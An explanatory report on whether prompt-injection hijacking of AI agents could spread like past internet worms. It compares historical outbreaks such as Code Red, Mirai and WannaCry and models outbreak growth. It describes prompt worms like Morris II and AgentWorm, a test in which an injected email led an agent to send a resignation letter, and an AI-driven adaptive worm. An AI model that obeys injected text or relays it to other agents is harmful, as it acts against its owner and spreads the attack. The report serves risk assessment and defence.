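# Could Hijacked AI Agents Spread Like an Internet Worm?

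## What is agent hijacking, and when would it count as a worm?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse the web, send messages or run commands for its owner. Agent hijacking means making an agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its owner's. The attacker usually does this by prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. Since 2024, researchers have shown that these instructions can also make the agent pass them on to other agents. This raises the question of whether hijacking could spread through hundreds of thousands of agents, as worms once spread through computers.

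The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, uses a definition close to the one above in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief applies it to chat assistants that run code and connect to other services, browsing agents that navigate the open web, coding agents that work inside a developer's software environment, and agents that companies build for themselves from kits. All of these interest attackers because they act with their owner's permissions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent in the company's browser as clicking and typing there "just as you would", with access to the same data.

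### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text before it. When an owner asks an agent to summarise the morning's emails, the software around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, the owner's request and the emails into one long text. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces hijacking to this merging of trusted instructions with outside data. The software can label the emails as data, but the model has no separate channel for instructions, so the label is only more input that influences its predictions.

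*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's software uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application for interview. The model reads that line along with the work history, and if it follows the line, it has treated the applicant's data as an instruction.

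Agent hijacking resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. CAISI calls agent hijacking the latest version of an "age-old" security problem. David C agrees that the two attacks are similar but thinks the comparison misleads people, because the SQL fix depends on a boundary between commands and input that a language model does not have. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confusable deputy", an assistant with real privileges whom an outsider can talk into using them. On this view, developers may never fully fix prompt injection and would do better to limit what the deputy is allowed to do.

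Training does help models resist prompt injection. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol model, trained against an automated attacker, failed a sixth as often on the company's hardest benchmark of direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model supplies the malicious text. Hijacking somebody else's agent is indirect injection, so the figure is encouraging but doesn't quite measure resistance to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest on the indirect form, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. This is good evidence that none of the models was immune, but with so many attempts, it is rather weak evidence of how often an ordinary attack would work.

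A successful injection can make an agent take a bad action, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. Gizmodo describes an OpenAI test in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The agent came across the email while drafting an out-of-office reply, and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

How much harm the action can do depends on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum repeats a rule of thumb that the danger of data theft rises sharply when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. To spread from agent to agent, an attack needs only untrusted text coming in and a way to send text where another agent will read it. Access to private data adds to the harm but isn't needed for the spread. A sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an agent's actions from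 changing the machine it runs on, is therefore only a partial defense, because a sandboxed agent that is allowed to send email can still pass the attack on.

Many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so hijacking one lasts only until the session ends. A hijacking has persistence, meaning the ability to survive a restart or the end of a session, only if its instructions are saved somewhere the agent will read again, such as its long-term memory. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can keep acting on a corrupted memory long after the original source is gone.

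### Worms, botnets and drive-by downloads

A worm is malicious code or text that copies itself from victim to victim without human effort for each one. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguished worms from viruses but conceded that the line is blurry. Viruses infect files that don't move on their own, so they need some user action to spread.

A worm needs a weakness that many victims share, a connection through which it can reach them, and something that starts each new copy running. Weaver and colleagues ranked worms by how their copies start, because this strongly affects how fast they spread. The slowest rely on a person opening an attachment. Others start when somebody logs in or restarts the machine, and faster ones use scheduled jobs such as automatic software updates. The fastest attack services that are always on, and start running as soon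 as they arrive.

A hijacked agent could fit in more than one place in this ranking. Nobody has to be fooled into opening anything, because the agent reads the mail itself. If it does so only when its owner asks for a summary, the infection has to wait for that request, much like the worms that waited for a login. An agent that checks the inbox every few minutes on its own is closer to the scheduled jobs. The same malicious message could therefore spread at very different speeds depending on how people have set up their agents.

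A botnet is a set of compromised machines or agents under one attacker's control, however the attacker gained that control. A botnet needs its victims to stay compromised and keep receiving orders, so persistence matters more for a botnet than for a worm that can do its damage in one pass. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) explain in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that an attacker who controls vast numbers of machines can flood services with traffic until they fail, steal or corrupt sensitive information on a large scale, or disrupt the network in subtler ways.

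A drive-by download infects a computer when its user visits a web page. *The Ghost In The Browser* (Provos, McNamee and colleagues, 2007) reported that a single visit to an infected site could be enough. The attack works when the victim visits with a flawed browser or plug-in. A firewall that blocks unexpected connections offers little protection, because the victim's own browser requested the page. Attackers used this method to build botnets, and *The Ghost in the Browser and Other Frightening Stories About Web Malware* (Provos, 2008) attributed a significant fraction of spam at the time to botnets formed with web malware.

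Drive-by downloads differ from worms in that visitors to an infected page do not infect each other, so cleaning the page stops new infections from it. The equivalent for agents would be a popular web page or shared document with hidden instructions that hijack agents that read it. This could in principle produce a very large number of victims, and even a botnet, without a worm.

A hijacking becomes a worm when the hijacked agent passes the attacker's instructions to other agents, which follow them and pass them on in turn. Whether the worm spreads widely depends on two quantities from epidemiology, the size of the susceptible pool and the reproduction number. The susceptible pool is the set of machines or agents that a given attack could infect if it reached them. The reproduction number is the average number of new infections caused by one infected member of a wholly susceptible pool. An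 outbreak can grow if this number is above one, but dies out if it is below one.

Under older usage, a piece of text could count as a worm even though it does nothing until a model reads it. Melissa, which Weaver and colleagues discuss as an email worm, was a script inside a Word document and could not run without Microsoft Word. Some would still object to the term, because the US government definition reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* requires a "self-contained program". A better reason for caution is that hijacked agents have a different kind of weakness. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) points out that spread between agents needs no memory corruption and no bug in a network protocol, because it works through the agent's normal business of reading text and acting on it. The victim's software may therefore have no faulty code to patch.

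### Three different things called "AI worms"

The press uses "AI worm" loosely. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes text that agents copied into their own emails and files during OpenAI's simulations, under a picture captioned "AI Worms". *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) uses nearly the same label for malware that breaks into ordinary computers. *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (The Hacker News, 2026) uses "mind viruses" for text that spreads between agents. These stories concern different threats, and evidence about one often has little bearing on another.

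A prompt worm is a set of instructions that spreads when each hijacked agent passes it to other agents. The first well-known example was Morris II, a 2024 laboratory demonstration against email assistants. Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* called it "a natural extension of prompt injection". *AgentWorm* (2026) extended the idea to separate long-running agents that communicate with one another.

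A package worm spreads through software registries, the public libraries from which programmers download ready-made components. When a developer installs a poisoned component, its malicious code steals the credentials the developer uses to publish software, then releases poisoned versions of the developer's own components to everyone who depends on them. The worm is ordinary code and does not need a language model to spread. People call it an AI worm when it also uses a coding agent it finds on the developer's machine as a tool, for example to search for valuable files. Weaver and colleagues described a similar threat in 2003. They noted that a worm could travel through automatic updates, and that an attacker might have to obtain the keys that sign the software if the update system was well protected.

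An AI-driven worm is malware that uses a language model to choose how to attack ordinary computers. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built one and released it inside a sealed test network. Older worms carried a fixed set of break-in methods, whereas this one examined each machine and worked out an approach to suit it. It ran a freely downloadable model on the computers it had captured, so no AI company could have cut it off. Mogensen (2026) reported on the work for *Scientific American* in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

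GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* uses "AI-enabled" in a different sense. It is about people using AI to help them write worms similar to those of 2017, and the finished worm might contain no AI.

Each kind of worm needs a different defense. Defenders can counter a prompt worm by restricting what agents read and send, or by training models to refuse the worm's instructions. If a worm spreads through packages, the registry can withdraw the poisoned components and cancel stolen credentials. Stopping an AI-driven worm requires conventional network security, because making agents harder to hijack would do almost nothing to slow it. Only the prompt worm is agent hijacking that spreads by itself. The other two are relevant mainly because an attacker who wants a mass outbreak may find one of them easier.

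### What "comparable to past worms" means

Whether an outbreak among agents would be comparable to an Internet worm depends on four things: how many victims it reaches, how fast it spreads, whether it spreads without human work for each victim, and how much harm it does.

The number of victims should be in the hundreds of thousands. Weaver and colleagues report that the Code Red worm infected about 360,000 machines in 2001, and Guan and colleagues report that WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of systems in 2017. An agent that received the malicious text but ignored it should not count as a victim, and one owner's agent that runs fifty sessions a day should count as one victim at most. It also helps to know how many agents were susceptible. Code Red infected only a small fraction of the roughly ten million machines running the web server software it attacked, but the infected machines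 may have been nearly all the vulnerable ones it could reach from the public internet.

One measure of speed is doubling time, the time it takes the number of infections to double during early growth. Code Red spread through the available machines in about 12 hours, and WannaCry spread within days. In practice, speed matters relative to the time defenders need to notice and respond. An infection that took a year to reach the same total would be a serious nuisance, but a different kind of event, because defenders would have much more time to respond.

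The third measure is how much work the attacker must do. Guan and colleagues frame it as the attacker's marginal cost per victim, which is close to zero for a worm. A criminal who hijacks a thousand agents by writing a thousand tailored emails has run a thousand separate attacks rather than released a worm. An attack can still count as a worm if it needs some action from its victims, as email worms did when they depended on people opening attachments. Requiring agents to ask their owners before sending anything would slow an outbreak or perhaps stop it, which would show in its speed and number of victims.

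Harm is the hardest of the four to infer from the others. NotPetya, also in 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage, according to an estimate cited by Guan and colleagues. Weaver and colleagues found that worms most commonly carried no working code beyond what they needed to spread, though even these worms could do damage through the traffic they generated. The range of harm is probably wider still for agents, because one agent may only be able to read public web pages while another can move money or delete a company's files.

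In 15 trials, the AI-driven worm of Guan and colleagues copied itself to an average of 20 of the 33 machines on a test network in seven days, with nobody directing it. This fully meets the third measure, but the trials don't show how many victims the worm would reach on the real internet, or how fast, because the researchers had given each test machine known weaknesses to find.

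## How did past worms, botnets and drive-by downloads reach mass scale?

### Worms that needed no click

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released the first worm to disrupt the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers and mainly served American researchers. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, investigated. Its report, *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), lists four ways the worm got into machines. It exploited two flaws in common utility programs, guessed passwords, and used "trusted host" lists, which let a user of one machine log in to another without a password. GAO points out that trusted hosts were a convenience, not a software flaw. Once the worm was on one machine, it could reach other machines that trusted it by doing what the first machine's user was allowed to do. A hijacked agent that emails its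 owner's contacts would spread in much the same way.

The worm could infect only Sun 3 and VAX computers running Berkeley versions of the Unix operating system (Spafford, 1991, *The Internet Worm Incident*). It infected the same machines repeatedly, until some were running so many copies that they could do nothing else. Within about a day, programmers at Berkeley and Purdue had published ways to stop it.

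The usual estimate that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers is poorly supported. GAO traced it to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at MIT, which someone then applied to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000 infections and losses of $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files, so most of the cost was staff time.

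Code Red comes close to being a controlled experiment in how worms spread, because two versions with one important difference appeared a week apart in July 2001. Both attacked the same flaw in Microsoft's web server software, had the same pool of vulnerable computers to infect, and looked for victims by trying internet addresses at random. In the 12 July version, every copy started its random number generator from the same value, so all the copies worked through the same lists of addresses and mostly found machines that were already infected or immune. It spread slowly and did little damage. In the 19 July version, each copy generated its own list, and the worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, at a peak of about 2,000 a minute.

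In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown measured the worm's outbreak by monitoring a large block of unused internet addresses for chance contacts from infected machines. The number of active infections rose around eight in the morning local time and fell as offices closed. Dedicated web servers run all night, so the researchers suspected that many victims were desktop computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server.

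Microsoft had released a patch 23 days before Code Red's main outbreak. Starting five days after the outbreak, Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of 10,000 of the infected machines every day. The share with the patch rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day through the end of July, although the worm was national news and experts had predicted its return on 1 August. The worm returned that day and infected about 275,000 machines by midnight. The patched share climbed from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. One estimate put the cost of recovering from Code Red and an unrelated successor, CodeRedII, at $2.6 billion.

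Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software in January 2003, spread far faster than Code Red. Code Red's doubling time was 37 minutes, while *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) put Slammer's at 8.5 seconds. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same team, explains the difference. A machine infected with Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and it managed about 11 attempts per second. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no answer, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, averaging about 4,000 a second early in the outbreak.

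Slammer infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Administrators began to filter its traffic within the hour, which reduced the load on networks but came too late to protect many machines. The worm carried no harmful payload, but its traffic alone put cash machines out of action, led airlines to cancel flights and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre near Seattle. Moore and colleagues counted only about 75,000 infected machines (a lower bound), probably fewer than Code Red infected, because fewer machines ran the vulnerable software.

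The Witty worm of March 2004 had an even smaller pool of vulnerable machines, because it attacked only firewall products from one company, Internet Security Systems. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) estimates that it infected at most 12,000 computers, but it reached nearly every vulnerable machine in about 45 minutes. Its author seems to have prepared a list of targets or a set of captured machines in advance, because 110 machines were already infected after ten seconds. Witty then overwrote random parts of its victims' disks, and within 12 hours half of the infected machines had stopped spreading it, mainly because they had crashed. The victims had all installed a firewall, but they had only one day to apply the fix before the worm appeared.

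### Conficker and Mirai

Conficker and Mirai both spread like worms and gave their controllers a botnet. ICANN (2010), the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, dates Conficker's first appearance to October 2008. The worm exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched that same month, and later versions also spread through weak passwords and USB sticks. By December it had infected millions of machines, according to *Cyber Security Community Joins Forces to Defeat Conficker Worm*.

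It is unclear how many millions of computers Conficker infected. Computerwoche's *Conficker group says worm 4.6 million strong* gives the count of the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers who had taken over some of the domains from which infected machines fetched their instructions. The group counted internet addresses, so a home computer whose address changed could be counted several times, while a whole office behind one shared address would be counted once. eWEEK's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* cites security companies' estimates of up to 9 million, but also a day of monitoring that found only 200,652 addresses in the network through which infected machines exchanged updates.

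Conficker was probably the largest of these outbreaks among ordinary computers, though its true size is uncertain, and its controllers made little use of it. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead -- Long Live Conficker* reports that the botnet still had well over 6 million machines a year after many people had expected it to strike in April 2009, and that it had shown very little activity in the preceding months.

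Mirai did much more damage with fewer and weaker machines. In 2016 it infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by logging in with factory-set usernames and passwords that the owners had never changed. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, describes how it spread. An infected device tried internet addresses at random, and when one answered, it tried ten logins from a list of 62. If one worked, the device reported the address to a central server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new victim. Nobody had to do anything for each device, so Mirai meets the definition of a worm, although the central installer may have slowed it down.

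Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling about every 75 minutes. It spread half as fast as Code Red and much more slowly than Blaster, a 2003 Windows worm that doubled every nine minutes. Mirai reached 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September and peaked at about 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers. By February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000. Its controllers used it to flood websites and internet companies with traffic. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* cites a report by OVH, a French hosting company, of an attack that exceeded a terabit per second, which would have been the largest of its kind on public record.

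Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the factory password still worked, so another infected device could infect it again. Code Red could also return after a restart removed it. A botnet can therefore last for months even if no single infection does, as long as new attempts arrive faster than owners fix the weakness. Agents that forget everything between sessions could also be hijacked again if the hijacking text kept reaching them.

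Antonakakis and colleagues also show that counting addresses can greatly overstate a botnet's size. They saw Mirai traffic from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, about 90 times the number of devices infected at the peak.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017 through a flaw in Windows file sharing. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and an anonymous group had published in April. Microsoft had released a patch in March. The worm spread without any action from users by trying addresses on both the local network and the internet. It encrypted the files on each machine it infected and demanded a ransom. Within days it had infected hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, even though a researcher had activated a kill switch in its code on the first day. British hospitals canceled appointments and diverted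 ambulances. Estimates of the total cost range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The US and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military. They broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used, and sent the worm out as a software update. Inside a company, it spread with the same leaked attack as WannaCry and with passwords collected from the memory of infected machines. The passwords let it take over even computers that were patched against the leaked attack. It made files unreadable, and paying the ransom did not bring them back.

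NotPetya spread mostly inside company networks and did not search the whole internet for victims, so there is no count of its victims as reliable as those for Code Red or Slammer. The shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. If the $10 billion estimate of total damage is roughly right, NotPetya is the most expensive worm on record, although it probably infected fewer machines than WannaCry. It was built to destroy data, and its victims included shipping lines, drug manufacturers and delivery companies that could not work without their computers.

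### ILOVEYOU and Samy

The worms described so far were programs that broke into machines or logged in to them. ILOVEYOU and Samy are closer to a prompt worm because each arrived as content that the victim's own software treated as instructions.

ILOVEYOU spread by email from 4 May 2000. The message asked the recipient to read an attached love letter, which was really a script. Windows hid the file extension that would have shown this, and ran the script when the recipient opened it. The script overwrote pictures and other files, then used Microsoft's Outlook mail program to send the same message to everyone in the address book. Within four days, the CERT Coordination Center, an internet emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, had received reports of more than 500,000 affected computers. Much larger figures circulate, with damage in the billions of dollars, but nobody measured ILOVEYOU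 as carefully as researchers later measured Code Red.

ILOVEYOU emailed itself to people in each victim's address book, so it didn't have to guess addresses, and the recipients recognised the sender. It still depended on recipients opening the attachment, and at that time enough of them did for it to spread widely.

In October 2005, Samy Kamkar, then 19, released the Samy worm on the social network MySpace by putting a script into his profile that got past the site's script filter. When a logged-in member viewed the profile, the member's browser ran the script with the member's permissions. The script sent Kamkar a friend request, added a line of praise for him to the member's profile and copied itself there, so that it would also infect the next visitor. After about 20 hours, over a million accounts had sent the request, and MySpace took the whole site offline to remove the worm.

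Samy was text on a web page and installed nothing on anyone's computer. A reader's browser acted on the text with the reader's authority and wrote it into another page, where more readers would come across it. A prompt worm would follow the same cycle, with an agent in place of the browser. The main difference is that every browser of the right type ran Samy's script exactly as written, whereas a language model may follow a malicious instruction one time and ignore it the next. Samy was also confined to a single website, so one company could see the entire outbreak and end it.

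| Outbreak | Victims | Time taken | Way in | Fix available beforehand | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | 1,000 to 6,000 computers | Hours | Software flaws, guessed passwords, trusted logins | No | Staff time, $100,000 to $10 million |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Over 500,000 computers reported | 4 days | Email attachment | No | Lost files, overloaded mail systems |
| Code Red, 2001 | 359,000 computers | Under 14 hours | Flaw in web server software | 23 days | $2.6 billion, including CodeRedII |
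| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 computers | 10 minutes for over 90% of the pool | Flaw in database software | 6 months | Network, cash machine and airline disruption |
| Witty, 2004 | At most 12,000 computers | 45 minutes | Flaw in firewall software | 1 day | Damaged disks |
| Samy, 2005 | Over 1 million MySpace accounts | About 20 hours | Script in a profile page | No | Website offline |
| Conficker, 2008 | Millions of computers | About 2 months | Windows flaw, later also weak passwords and USB sticks | Weeks at most | Clean-up |
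| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 devices at peak | 4 months (64,500 in the first 20 hours) | Factory-set passwords | No | Very large traffic floods |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of thousands of computers | Days | Flaw in Windows file sharing | 2 months | Encrypted files, hospital disruption |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No reliable count | Hours to days | Software update, then Windows flaws and stolen passwords | 3 months, for the flaws | About $10 billion |

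### Drive-by downloads and exploit kits

By the mid-2000s, breaking into computers directly from the internet had become harder. *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) suggests that firewalls, and home routers that hide several computers behind one address, had made such attacks less profitable. Drive-by downloads got past both the firewalls and the routers.

The study searched Google's copy of the web for such pages between January and October 2007. Software scored about a billion pages a day for suspicious features and passed about a million to a stricter test. In that test, a simulated Windows computer opened each page in an unpatched browser and ran for about two minutes. Provos and colleagues called a page malicious only if the visit caused changes such as new files or new running programs and at least one antivirus program flagged what the page had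 sent.

They tested 66.5 million addresses in this way and found 3.4 million malicious pages on 181,699 sites. The first filter caught only about 60% of malicious pages, so the true number was probably higher. The study did not estimate how many visitors' computers were infected, and a visitor with an up-to-date browser might have been safe on many of the pages.

About 1.3% of Google searches returned at least one malicious page, and about 6,000 of the million addresses that appeared most often in search results belonged to sites that were malicious at some point during the study. Avoiding disreputable sites did not help much, because most infected pages were ordinary ones whose owners had no part in the attack. Attackers had infected them by breaking into the server, posting malicious content in a forum or blog that did not filter it, or buying advertising.

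Advertising gave drive-by downloads particularly wide reach. Only 2% of the malicious sites delivered malware through adverts, but those sites accounted for 12% of malicious search results, counting each time a site appeared. Advertising networks resold space to one another, so a site's owner often didn't know who had supplied an advert. In one case, a banner on a Dutch radio station's website sent the browser through a chain of advertisers in Germany, the United States and the Netherlands to a site in Austria that installed malware. Infections through adverts rose and fell suddenly, because one central change could add an advert to thousands of sites or remove it from them.

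Only a little over 9,000 sites supplied the malware for the 181,699 infected sites. More than 21,000 infected sites led to the largest supply network. Many infected sites sent visitors to more than one network, which fits a market in which some people supplied visitors and others supplied the malware.

Exploit kits made that market easy to enter. An exploit kit is a web server package of ready-made attacks on browsers and plug-ins. It checks which software each visitor is using, picks an attack that should work on it and installs the customer's chosen malware. The kit's developer adds new attacks as old ones stop working, and the customer gets a control page with statistics on visitors and infections. Blackhole, the leading kit of the early 2010s, could be rented by the day. Customers could pay people who hacked websites to send them visitors, or pay others for each successful installation,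 so they didn't need to be able to write any part of a botnet to build one.

Drive-by downloads were a workable alternative to a worm. The Srizbi botnet grew partly through an early exploit kit called MPack. Antonakakis and colleagues cite an estimate of 400,000 machines for Srizbi, more than Code Red infected, and state that it sent over half of all botnet spam. Growth through drive-by downloads depends on how much web traffic the attacker can capture or buy, so it is slower and more expensive than a successful worm. But the attacker can choose the victims, avoid attention and replace machines as owners clean them.

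### What the large outbreaks had in common

Across these outbreaks, the number of vulnerable machines limited the total infected, and speed had little to do with it. Slammer and Witty were the fastest worms in the table and infected nearly every machine they could, but few machines were vulnerable to them. Mirai doubled more slowly than Code Red but infected more machines. Each large outbreak also depended on many machines having something in common. Usually this was one company's software, but the devices Mirai infected came from many manufacturers and shared only their bad passwords.

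The attacker also needed a way to reach vulnerable targets. Guessing addresses at random worked as long as computers accepted connections from unknown machines. ILOVEYOU and Samy spread through people's existing contacts, and NotPetya came in through an update that companies had reason to trust. The first version of Code Red had the same pool of targets as its successor and failed only because its copies kept trying the same addresses.

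Most of the large outbreaks needed no action from the victim, or only something the victim was going to do anyway, such as viewing a web page. ILOVEYOU is the exception in the table, but even there the victim only had to open a letter from a friend.

Slow patching was the least essential of these conditions, though nearly every account of the worms mentions it. It made Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry much bigger than they would otherwise have been. But Witty succeeded one day after the fix came out, and Mirai depended on passwords for which there was no patch to install. Shannon and Moore concluded from Witty that relying on users to install patches was not viable. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so people defending agents would be in a position more like that of Mirai's defenders, able to reduce the weakness but not remove it with one update.

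These cases are a biased sample, because researchers mostly write detailed studies of worms that have already become large. Moore and colleagues mention several that spread only to a limited extent: WANK in 1989, which attacked VAX machines on a network called SPAN, and the Ramen and Lion worms of early 2001, which attacked flaws in widely used Unix and Linux software. Ramen and Lion had vulnerable machines within reach and didn't need anyone to click on anything. In May 2019, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw called BlueKeep and warned that a worm could use it as WannaCry had used the earlier flaw. A scan that month found nearly a million exposed machines. Criminals did exploit BlueKeep, but no large worm followed. Many vulnerable machines and an open route to them make a mass outbreak possible, but someone also has to build a working worm and want to release it.

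### How often large worms have occurred since 2017

Since WannaCry in 2017, no worm is publicly known to have infected hundreds of thousands of ordinary computers within days. NotPetya came six weeks after WannaCry and did more damage, but probably infected fewer machines. The package worms of recent years are a separate case because they spread among software developers.

Nine and a half years without a large worm only loosely limits how often such worms occur. If they arrive at random at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in 9.5 years is e^(−9.5r). This falls to 5% when r is about 0.32, so the quiet period is still just compatible with about one large worm every three years.

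The earlier record suggests that the rate has fallen. A deliberately short list for the 18 years from 2000 to 2017 has five worms on it, namely ILOVEYOU, Code Red, Blaster, Conficker and WannaCry. Conficker took weeks to spread, not days, but is included because it was so much larger. At that rate, the chance of no such worm in the following 9.5 years would be about 7%. Other worms of the early 2000s, such as Nimda and Sasser, arguably belong on the list, and adding them would lower that chance further. However, starting the count just after a large worm makes the quiet period look longer than starting at a random date would. Automatic updates and firewalls that are on by default have probably reduced the rate, and so has a change in what criminals want, since a ransomware gang earns more from a few carefully chosen companies than from a worm that attracts the attention of governments around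 the world.

Routers, cameras and similar devices have a less reassuring record. Mozi, a botnet that spread from device to device from 2019, infected more than a million over its lifetime by some counts, but these were counts of addresses and have the weakness already described. Owners rarely update such devices, and many stay connected for years with nobody looking after them. Large self-spreading outbreaks have become rare where somebody maintains the machines and updates arrive automatically, but have continued where neither is true. Agents could end up in either group, depending on who runs them.

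## What decides whether an infection grows or dies out?

Suppose an infected agent passes the attacker's text to k other agents in each cycle (an hour, a day or any other fixed period). Each contact causes an infection with probability s, and at the end of the cycle owners clean a share g of all infected agents. With k = 5, s = 0.4 and g = 0.05, 100 infected agents infect 200 more, and owners then clean 15 of the 300. That leaves 285, or 2.85 times the original number.

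In general the factor is (1 + ks)(1 − g), as long as nearly all the agents contacted are still uninfected. The outbreak grows if this factor is above one, which happens when ks is greater than g/(1 − g). In the example, ks is 2, far above the threshold of 0.053.

The reproduction number is the average number of infections an agent causes while it is infected. An infection lasts 1/g cycles on average, or 20 cycles if g is 0.05. In each cycle the agent causes ks infections, of which a share 1 − g survives the cleaning, so the reproduction number is ks(1 − g)/g. It exceeds one under exactly the condition above. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, express the same idea by multiplying the number of contacts during an infection's lifetime by the probability that a contact adopts the unsafe behavior. They warn that a benchmark can't directly give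 the reproduction number, because it also depends on how agents are connected and how fast they recover.

Close to the threshold, a small difference in the success rate can decide whether an outbreak grows or shrinks. With k = 5 and g = 0.05, a success rate of 1% gives ks = 0.05, just below the 0.053 needed for growth. The outbreak then shrinks by 0.25% per cycle and takes about 277 cycles to halve. At a success rate of 2%, it would double about every 16 cycles.

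An attack can still infect many agents when its reproduction number R is below the threshold of one. Each starting infection then leads on average to 1/(1 − R) infections in total, including itself. In the 1% case, R is 0.95, so the average is 20. Above the threshold, an outbreak that starts from one agent can still die out by chance early on.

### The logistic curve and Slammer

No outbreak can keep growing by the same factor, because more and more contacts reach victims that are already infected. Staniford and colleagues described this slowdown for Code Red with the equation da/dt = ba(1 − a), where a is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected and b is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Its solution, the logistic curve, rises exponentially at first, with a doubling time of 0.69/b hours, and then flattens as a approaches one. The model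 assumes that the worm picks its targets at random, that every infected machine is equally good at finding victims, and that nobody patches or cleans any machines during the outbreak.

The curve fitted Code Red's first outbreak reasonably well with b = 1.8 per hour. When the worm returned on 1 August, b was only about 0.7, and Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the 11 days between outbreaks. The daily tests by Moore, Shannon and Brown had found that only about a third of infected machines were patched by then. In the model, only a shortage of vulnerable machines can slow the worm, so the effects of filtering or of machines being switched off could look like patching. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, by Zou, Gong and Towsley, extends the model to include countermeasures by users and internet providers,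 and an infection rate that falls as the worm congests the network.

Slammer shows the limits of the simple calculation. If infections double every 8.5 seconds, one infected machine becomes 75,000 after about 16 doublings, or two and a quarter minutes. Even with the flattening of the logistic curve, the infection would reach 90% of the pool after about two minutes and 45 seconds. The outbreak that Moore and colleagues measured took up to ten minutes to reach 90%.

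The main reason for the difference was limited bandwidth. At the early rate of 4,000 packets a second each, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million packets a second. The total reached only about 55 million a second, after roughly three minutes, because the copies were competing for the same connections. Moore and colleagues describe how some networks also failed under the load. The logistic equation doesn't account for a worm slowing its own spread in these ways.

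The size of the pool has little effect on how long an outbreak takes. An outbreak needs only two more doublings to spread through a pool of 300,000 than through a pool of 75,000, and most of the doublings happen while it is still small enough to miss.

### A projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* applied this arithmetic to 40,000 agents running OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal agents. It assumed k = 5 and used success rates from laboratory trials, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 depending on the language model. Its equation adds cleaning to the logistic curve:

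di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi, with β = ln(1 + ks) and γ = −ln(1 − g)

Here i is the infected share, and the logarithms turn the factors per cycle into continuous rates. The threshold for an outbreak to grow is β > γ, which is equivalent to ks > g/(1 − g). Cleaned agents immediately become susceptible again, so an outbreak above the threshold never ends. It levels off at an infected share of 1 − γ/β, where new infections balance cleaning.

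| Contacts (k) | Success rate (s) | Cleaned per cycle (g) | Early growth per cycle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.84 | 5% | × 4.9 | Levels off at 97% infected |
| 5 | 0.40 | 5% | × 2.9 | Levels off at 95% |
| 5 | 0.84 | 50% | × 2.6 | Levels off at 58% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 50% | × 1.5 | Levels off at 37% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 50% | × 0.8 | Dies out |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5% | × 0.998 | Dies out very slowly |

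The first five rows follow the published projection, and the last is the 1% example above. Even if owners cleaned half of the infected agents in every cycle, 15,000 to 23,000 agents would be infected at any one time.

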